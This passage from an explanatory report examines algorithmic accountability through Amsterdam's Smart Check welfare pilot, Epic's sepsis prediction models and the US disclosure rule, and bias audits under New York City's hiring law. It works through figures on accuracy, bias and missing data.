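| Who chose the cases | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Gender more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, before the pilot | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
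| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Neither | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold of 0.56 was too low. It had been trained on files in which problems were far more common than among ordinary applicants. The city could have raised the threshold, but it had no similarly simple way to fix the bias.

The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, its research platform, the final evaluation found that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives. This is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding that the model flagged more people and was right about as often, which implies more false positives. Lighthouse's account is better supported because Lighthouse published its code and the aggregate data. However, caseworkers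 had stopped making their own selection during the pilot, so both accounts compare the model with caseworkers' performance at another time.

#### How firm the reversal is

Lighthouse Reports gives the 22% difference between women and men without group sizes or a margin of error. A rough calculation suggests that chance could account for it. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 18.3% of the women, a difference of 3.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 7.0). If the model wrongly flagged more people than this, the evidence of bias would be stronger. In its evaluation, the city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

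It is also unclear how much of the reversal came from the model. A flag counts as wrong if investigators find no problem, and caseworkers' flags had also included more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals. Investigators may be quicker to clear these applicants, whoever flagged them, or the people who applied in 2023 may have differed from earlier applicants. The totals for each group are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

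Lighthouse also had to trust the city partly. European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city sent back the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the newsroom knew of. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some of its new figures differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, which largely agreed with internal reports.

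The pilot is therefore good evidence that the earlier bias test did not establish how the model would behave in use, but weaker evidence that the model had a lasting bias against women and Dutch nationals.

#### Why the city stopped anyway

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, a condition he had set. Some of the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but the burden of proof was on the city, so an inconclusive result was enough to stop the project. City councillors endorsed the decision in April 2024.

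Groot Wassink later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him if he had defended an algorithm with "enormous bias". The prospect of having to justify the model to elected politicians seems to have influenced him, as Bovens's account of accountability would predict, even though the council never had to punish anyone. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte.

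### What the code revealed in Rotterdam

Some biases can be detected without a live trial. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and in an average year it investigated about 1,000 of those with the highest scores. After nearly two years of requests and negotiations, Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data, but accidentally included it in the source code of a file of charts.

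The journalists made two copies of these data, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran the model on both. The copies were otherwise identical, so any difference in a person's score had to come from gender. They tested all 315 inputs and found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents, young people and people who spoke poor Dutch. Some inputs recorded caseworkers' subjective assessments, including comments on physical appearance. Rotterdam's code contained a test for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used it.

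This was strong evidence of how the model worked, but the journalists had no data on its accuracy for different groups. They could show that being a woman raised a score, but not whether the model wrongly flagged women more often than men. Checking that required the results of investigations, which the city of Amsterdam had collected.

### The public entry after the pilot

The Netherlands has a national Algorithm Register, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use or are developing. Amsterdam added Smart Check in the spring of 2023. The English version of the entry is titled *Researchworthiness*, a machine translation of a Dutch term for whether a case merits investigation.

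The entry lists the types of data the model used and links to an assessment of its effects on privacy. It describes a process in which one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the benefit. It also describes training to stop staff from trusting the model too much.

But the entry lacks the pilot's results. In June 2026 the English version still listed three advantages of the model: it treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics, assessed applications better than staff and led to fewer unnecessary investigations. The city had evidence for such claims before the pilot. The entry also still said that the city would decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents, although the city had decided to stop more than two years earlier. It listed Smart Check as "out of use" but did not explain why.

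The city last edited the entry on 10 September 2025. Carelessness is a more likely explanation than concealment, because the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* lists dozens of entries that the city edited between 9 and 17 September. Someone probably updated them in bulk without reconsidering their contents.

In October 2023, Amsterdam's audit office had already told the city to expand the register and improve its quality. The city accepted the advice in its official reply, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Bits of Freedom (2025), a digital rights group, examined the ten largest Dutch municipalities and concluded that they give the public too little information about their algorithms. It also requested their impact assessments under the freedom of information law, and eight of the ten missed the legal deadline for a decision.

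### What Canada's register leaves out

Canada's federal government published its first AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in it, which belong to 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies.

The four researchers coded each entry using an existing framework for public-sector algorithms. The framework covers the algorithm (its data, the kind of help it gives and its uncertainty), the bureaucracy around it (resources, training and law) and the discretion of the staff who use it. One researcher did the first round of coding, then all four discussed and revised the codes. They also noted what entries did not mention.

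About 86% of the systems are for government employees rather than the public, and 24% of entries do not specify the data involved. Entries often describe expected efficiency gains but rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Some describe a system as a pilot, while others mention no uncertainty or risk.

The Canada Border Services Agency's Fuzzy Search helps flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. Its entry contains almost no information about how officers review the flags, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag is a suggestion or automatically triggers a check. Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process visa applications, is not listed under that name.

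Das and colleagues studied the register, not the systems in use, so a missing description of training does not prove that officers receive none. The researchers did not measure how consistently different people would apply their codes, and they mostly describe the omissions without counting them. Their evidence does support the narrower claim that someone who relies on the register often cannot find out how a system affects decisions.

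More detailed entries would help with this problem but would not have prevented the one in Amsterdam. The Smart Check entry covers staff roles and training, which many Canadian entries omit, but it still misleads readers about how well the model worked. A register would need a rule that public bodies add trial results, and someone would have to check that they did.

### An objection to the purpose

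The strongest opposition to Smart Check came from the Participation Council, a city advisory committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented the project to the council in late 2021. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It wrote that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone's personal data was "disproportionate".

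The city responded by reducing the number of variables in the model and removing age, which the council considered discriminatory. This dealt with part of the criticism, but changing the variables could not satisfy people who thought the city should not screen applicants this way at all. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte had all approved the project, and it went ahead.

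The Participation Council could question the city and judge its answers, but it could not impose consequences. Elected councillors had more power but heard about the pilot only in March 2023, the month the city planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that officials were informing councillors rather than asking for their approval. The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024.

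Supporters of Smart Check reply that cancelling it returned the work to caseworkers, who were biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, sees the cancellation as a decision in favour of that biased process. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asks why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. A month before the cancellation, the city of Amsterdam agreed with the audit office that bias is at least as hard to detect in human decisions as in algorithmic ones.

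This is a good reply to anyone who thinks cancelling the model made the system fair. The pilot did not show that Smart Check was more biased than the caseworkers, but it did not show that the model was better either, and the city needed some benefit to justify the cost and the additional use of personal data. The reply also does not address the Participation Council's objections. Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member, agreed that the existing process was discriminatory and said the council had always maintained this. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, burdensome paperwork and officials' distrust of welfare recipients.

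People who accept profiling in principle may still think its purpose matters. The Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit convened a committee to consider Rotterdam's use of risk profiles to select welfare recipients for re-examination. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), the committee accepted such profiling under strict conditions, and would allow more variables if the city aimed to help people rather than pursue suspicions. De Zwart has suggested that Amsterdam could build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

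Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would no longer use AI to evaluate applications. Amsterdam has promised a report on bias among its human staff, but by June of that year it had postponed the report several times.

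## Prediction tools in hospitals: vendor documents and results on the ward

Amsterdam tried Smart Check on real applicants before deciding whether to rely on it. American hospitals often skip that step when they install software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, and trust the vendor's accuracy figures instead.

One of the most widely used prediction tools warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are easy to confuse with other illnesses. Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes, the model uses the patient's record to compute a score from 0 to 100, and staff receive an alert if the score reaches a threshold. Epic describes the model in a "model brief" on a website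 that only institutions with an account can access.

### The test at Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients, covering 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, and found an area under the curve of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026).

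The area under the curve is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. At Michigan the model ranked about 63 of every 100 such pairs of patients correctly, whereas Epic's figures imply 76 to 83.

Staff also need to know how many alerts are correct, which depends on the threshold and on how common sepsis is. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis and 17% of the others. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, so in 1,000 stays:

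- 66 patients develop sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them;
- 934 patients do not, and the model flags 159 of them;
- staff receive alerts about 181 patients, or 18% of the total.

The share of correct alerts is therefore

22 / 181 = 12%

Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and the model would still miss two-thirds of the cases.

### Why late scores do not count

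Epic and the Michigan researchers disagreed partly because they defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but calls billing codes imprecise and objects to how Epic determined when sepsis began.

The timing matters because version 1 of the model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, and the order pushes the patient's score above the threshold at one o'clock. An evaluator who counts that score will credit the model with a correct prediction, although the doctor had already made the diagnosis and the alert could not have helped.

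Later evaluations therefore exclude late scores. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) ignored every score from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis. A stricter test also ignored scores from after a clinician first showed suspicion of sepsis by ordering antibiotics, a culture of blood or another body fluid, or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis. The stricter test lowered the newer model's results only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90 across four health systems.

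The drop was larger at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate order. Some of the model's apparent accuracy may have reflected the actions of clinicians who were already worried about the patient.

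### The same model in different hospitals

Patel and colleagues pooled 22 independent evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, covering more than 2.3 million patients.

| What the tool predicts | Area under the curve, according to Epic | Pooled result of outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Intensive care or death | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
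| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

Epic's figures were higher in every row, but sometimes only slightly. The differences for intensive care and readmission are too small to matter to most hospitals. The pooled results may themselves be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing findings.

An average also doesn't show how well the tool will work in a particular hospital. The sepsis figure includes nine hospitals in one network, where the same model scored between 0.54 and 0.72. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish from very sick patients' other problems.

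Nine hospitals are too few to establish firmly that the tool scores lower where sepsis is more common. Its scores were lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of stays. But it scored only 0.60 in a hospital with a rate of 6.5%, and about 0.7 in three hospitals with rates between 7% and 8.5%.

In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, Epic replied that the pooled studies mostly concerned its first-generation models. The company said that its current sepsis model can adapt to each hospital and that it already advises customers to validate models locally.

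### Version 2

The reply is partly justified. Epic released version 2 in 2022, the year after the Michigan study, and addressed several of the researchers' criticisms. Hospitals can now train the model on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits and stays, after all four health systems had trained it on their own data. To compare the health systems fairly, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

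| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1 scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so version 2 performed better. Epic reported scores of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, close to the outside results.

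The thresholds differ so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its cases. Selbst, boyd and colleagues would call this a portability trap.

The last row of the table reflects a limit of the model, which cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour until the laboratory returns a blood count. The researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. If those patients count as missed, the model caught only about 42% of Michigan's cases (70% × 60%), though doctors may have recognised many of the excluded patients without help.

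The percentages in the table also treat a whole visit or stay as one prediction, but a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether this patient will develop sepsis soon. Only one in every 21 to 35 scores above the threshold was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeated alerts for eight hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

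A high area under the curve does not guarantee a useful threshold. Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's opioid risk score in three large health systems. The score ranked patients well, with an area under the curve of 0.815, but it underestimated the risk of those who came to harm and flagged very few of them.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. The published criticism seems to have influenced Epic more than many of its customers.

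### How a hospital can test a model on its own patients

Mass General Brigham tested version 2 before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues describe a procedure that other hospitals could follow:

1. Match each of the model's inputs to the hospital's own records, then train the model on past patients. They used about 250,000 visits and stays from early 2023.
2. Run the model silently on new patients. From March to August 2024 it scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores.
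3. Decide what counts as sepsis and when it begins, and read a sample of records by hand to check that the computer applies the definition correctly.
4. Measure accuracy at several thresholds, for different groups of patients and types of ward, and week by week in case it declines.

A silent test avoids a problem that Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge in their study. Their hospitals were already using the alerts, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert could help make its own prediction come true. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after the switch to version 2, which is reassuring, but all four systems had already been using version 1 alerts.

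The model's measured performance depended on how sepsis was defined. Among the same 198,494 visits and stays, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases of sepsis by the definition that researchers mostly use, but only 2,366 by one based on Medicare's rules for measuring hospital quality. The model's area under the curve was 0.89 for the first definition and 0.94 for the second. Yet fewer of its alarms were false under the first, because there were more cases to find. A vendor could report whichever combination of definition and measure looked best without misreporting anything.

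The choice of patients matters just as much. About 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department. A tool can fairly easily give someone with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with sepsis, and every such pair raises the area under the curve. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the area under the curve was 0.75 rather than 0.89. Comparing version 2's best result, 0.92, with the 0.63 from Michigan in 2021 would also be misleading, because the Michigan figure covered only hospital stays.

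### Whether patients benefit

A silent test cannot show whether alerts help patients, because nobody acts on them. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not measure this either. A model could predict sepsis accurately and still be useless if doctors already know which patients are at risk. Many false alarms would not necessarily make a model useless if staff could check them quickly.

*Early clinical evaluation* of a children's model suggests that the second case is possible. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments in a large children's health system. When a child's score passed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse's work, and clinicians then called a "sepsis huddle" to discuss the child. The model was less accurate in use than its vendor had reported. Care nevertheless became faster:

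| | Before the alerts | After the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 | 1,114 |
| Average time to first antibiotics | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days, among sepsis cases | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |

Children also received their first rapid dose of intravenous fluid about 17 minutes sooner (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8). The improvement in antibiotics was borderline statistically significant, and chance could easily explain the difference in deaths.

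The study compares two periods, so the alerts may not account for all of the improvement. Staff could have become faster for other reasons, and the huddles might have worked just as well with a simpler trigger. Sepsis was also slightly more common in the second period, possibly because clinicians had begun to recognise milder cases. If so, the death rate would have fallen even if no child received better care. Randomly assigning some patients or wards to the alerts would help to show how much difference the alerts made.

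### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Wong, Currey and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no major differences in accuracy beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. But their definition of sepsis counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors overlooked sepsis more often in one group, the untreated patients would not be counted as cases, and this comparison could not reveal the problem.

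Obermeyer and colleagues found a related fault in 2019 in an algorithm that selected patients for additional care. It predicted spending accurately, but spending understated the needs of Black patients. Local validation would probably not have exposed this, because it only tests how well a model predicts the chosen outcome.

Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to begin earlier, by establishing who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the proxy represented the real goal. They warn of "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval. To ask these questions, a hospital needs to know what a tool predicts and how its developers built it.

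### The US disclosure rule

Since January 2025, a federal rule has required many developers to provide that information. The rule comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies patient-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to the National Law Review.

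The rule defines a predictive tool broadly, as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. If certified software includes one, the developer must give users 31 "source attributes". HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) list many of them:

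- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what it predicts, its intended use and the uses it is not suitable for;
- the data that developers used to train and test it;
- its known risks, how well it performs and how the developer validated it;
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it.

The developer must explain the tool's source attributes in plain language, on the screen or through a link, and must also manage the tool's risks. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that this information should help users decide for themselves whether a tool is fair, valid and effective. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers.

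A hospital could have learned from such a label that the care algorithm predicted cost, or that a sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. The label would have been less useful for judging accuracy. Epic's customers had access to its figure of 0.76 to 0.83, but they could not tell from it how well the model would work on their own wards.

#### The decision to remove it

On 29 December 2025 the department proposed to abolish these requirements, which it called AI "model cards". The proposal was part of a plan to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria and revise seven (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026).

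The department published the final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It dropped much of the plan and removed only 14 criteria, but it kept the proposal to end the AI requirements. From 28 December 2026, developers will no longer have to provide the source attributes or manage risks under the rule.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while caring for patients, and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. It also considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and for a separate federal rule against discrimination. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the department expects the whole deregulatory package to save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers far more than the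 AI requirements. The EHR Association (2026), which represents software developers, welcomed several parts of the package but did not single out the change to the AI requirements.

A large majority of the public comments on the removal opposed it. According to Nonalgorithmic, some argued that the label's main readers were the committees that choose, buy and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. These committees could use the label to question a vendor before a purchase and to compare the vendor's promises with later results. Nonalgorithmic adds that many prediction tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

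The opponents have the better argument about who reads the label. A doctor on a night shift has no time to study training data, so low use at the bedside is weak evidence about whether the label helps a purchasing committee. ONC has better reason to doubt that the label improved care, but the requirement had been in force for less than two years, leaving little time to find out.

Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts and test the tools themselves, but this is harder for small hospitals. Epic recommends training version 2 on at least 35,000 visits or stays. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together had 11,215 in five and a half months, so either would need nearly three years to collect enough.

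## New York City's hiring law: audits that employers must publish

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain hiring software to commission a bias audit every year and publish a summary of the results. This approach is more public than the federal rule on medical prediction tools, which obliged developers to inform their customers. The city adopted the law in late 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two delays and two rounds of public comment on the detailed rules. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), no other jurisdiction had ever mandated bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

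An employer who uses a covered tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, has three duties:

- to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and combinations of the two;
- to post a summary of the latest audit on the employment section of its website;
- to tell candidates that it will use the tool, and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

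Employment agencies have the same duties. The law covers jobs in the city and remote jobs that report mainly to an office there. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

Under the law, an employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups must publish the gap but can keep using the tool, unless doing so breaks a separate anti-discrimination law, which a different city agency enforces. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Auditors don't have to check for bias against disabled, pregnant or older applicants.

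### An employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP defines that phrase to cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion supported by people or other evidence.

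Suppose two employers buy the same program for scoring CVs. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions and gives the interview and a writing test 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives all three equal weight, so it does not. An applicant could receive the same score at both companies, but only the first would have to tell her that it uses the program.

Outsiders cannot see these weights, and many managers probably could not state them, since few people hire by formula. The law has no formal procedure for challenging an employer's view that its tool is exempt.

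The law places the duties on employers because the city has no power over software companies based elsewhere. But most employers lease their tools, and they and their auditors usually lack access to the vendor's training data and the model's inner workings.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares a group's selection rate with that of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example. A tool considers 100 men and 100 women, and advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

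selection rate for men: 50 / 100 = 0.50

selection rate for women: 40 / 100 = 0.40

impact ratio for women: 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection process puts a group at a disadvantage. The tool in the example would just satisfy this four-fifths rule, because the ratio for women is exactly 0.8. This rule of thumb does not settle whether an employer has discriminated, whichever side of 0.8 the ratio falls on. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the rule or set any other threshold.

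Now suppose that 40 more women applied, the tool rejected all of them, and the employer had not recorded their sex. The auditor has to report that 40 applicants are missing from the calculation, but the published ratio is still 0.80. The true figures are:

selection rate for women: 40 / 140 = 0.286

impact ratio for women: 0.286 / 0.50 = 0.57

The tool now falls far short of four-fifths, although nobody has miscalculated anything.

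Gerchick and colleagues turn this into a general check. If *x* applicants have no recorded sex, they assume that all of them belong to the group in question and leave the other groups unchanged. The group's selection rate must then lie between two extremes:

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*)

For the women in the example, these are 40/140 and 80/140. Dividing them by the men's rate of 0.50 gives ratios of 0.57 and 1.14, so the published 0.80 is compatible with either a serious disadvantage for women or a slight advantage. An auditor could narrow the range by stating how many of the unrecorded applicants the tool advanced, but the law does not require this.

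### Searching for the audits

DCWP keeps no central collection of audits, so anyone who wants to read them has to search employers' websites. In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits as a diligent job seeker might. The sample of 391 employers came mainly from those that had recently hired Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked everything the students had found.

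| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. Students who found no audit in the time allowed had clicked through 19 pages on average. Employers put the documents in page footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, often among privacy notices and diversity statements. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that the law did not cover its tool.

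It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law, but the search cannot show this. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing:

- the employer uses no such tool;
- it uses one but has not heard of the law;
- it has decided that its tool is exempt;
- it is still looking for an auditor or waiting for one;
- it has an audit but has chosen to withhold it;
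- it sends notices to candidates privately;
- it has posted the documents where nobody can find them.

Some employers that publish no audit are violating the law, and others are acting legally. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for the public's uncertainty about which are which. Researchers can count the employers that visibly comply, but they cannot calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

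The researchers also wrote to the employers with the help of Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits, and one said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

The sample is not typical of the city, since it leans towards professional jobs and drew on a list that included employers already known to have published audits, which may have raised the count. But the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. Neither problem affects the main finding that a motivated applicant can rarely tell whether the law protects her.

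### What the published audits measure

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year trying to find every audit. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and position. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some vendors.

Their collection included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track applicants. This comparison has the same weakness as the Cornell search, because some tracking software only stores applications, and some of these companies may not let a score outweigh other criteria.

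The audits themselves were often incomplete or inconsistent:

| What Gerchick and colleagues found | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with no identifiable date of first use, which the law requires | 86% |
| Audits that lacked the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits that did not identify the job | 62% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1, which the legal definition rules out | 54% |
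| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |

An audit reports many ratios, some for small groups, so one low value could be due to chance. The last figure therefore does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. All the low values came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

In several audits, more applicants lacked demographic data than had it. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which is unlikely because it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to a single group. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Auditors are also allowed to omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

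An auditor may pool the records of several employers that use the same tool. This gives a larger sample, but an employer can then publish an audit that contains very little of its own data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and the reports appear to include results from the same analyses. If one of these companies set an unusually high cut-off and rejected far more women as a result, the shared figures could hide it.

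If there are too few real records, the auditor may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. The law sets no standard for how realistic these data must be. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Such scores will differ little between large groups, however the real tool behaves, because they don't depend on anyone's race. In another audit, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group.

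**The wrong cut-off.** Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to decide who advances. For these, the law compares the shares of each group that score above the median, the middle score of the whole sample. Few employers make that their cut-off. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1. But the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, and 15 of them are men. The ratio among the people who get an interview is

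(5 / 100) / (15 / 100) = 0.33

The audit would be correct and complete, but it would not help the women who applied, because its calculation leaves out the employer's own decision. Selbst, boyd and colleagues call this kind of omission a framing trap.

Changes are also hard to track. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers and auditors overwrote the previous audit by posting the new one at the same address, and many audits gave no version number to show whether the tool had changed.

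### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

A weak audit can do more harm than no audit if people trust it. Gerchick and colleagues found several possible cases of audit-washing. One audit based entirely on test data came with a dashboard that marked every result green, for "clear". A vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no biases influenced its screening features, but the public version omitted the size of each group and the number of applicants with missing data. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anyone.

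The law bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the outcome. But the employer still chooses and pays the auditor, as X does for its annual audit in Europe. An auditor who publishes harsh findings may lose the next contract, and an employer who expects a bad result can look for a more lenient firm, which is called "opinion shopping". An auditor could also try several sets of data and report the one that makes the tool look best. Wright and colleagues point out that air pollution researchers have found false data from both regulated companies and the third-party auditors who monitored them.

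Interviews with auditors suggest that employers also distort the public record after an audit is done. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed the auditors for *Auditing Work* (2024), a companion study to the Cornell search. Wright and colleagues report that some auditors said many, perhaps most, tools on the market would violate the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. The auditors also said they had difficulty getting the data they needed, and worried that the law's vagueness would help employers select favourable figures.

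These accounts help to explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues analysed from the Cornell search were below 0.8. The tools may have been unusually fair, or the measurements may have been wrong, but employers may also have published good results and withheld bad ones. At least one employer removed an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

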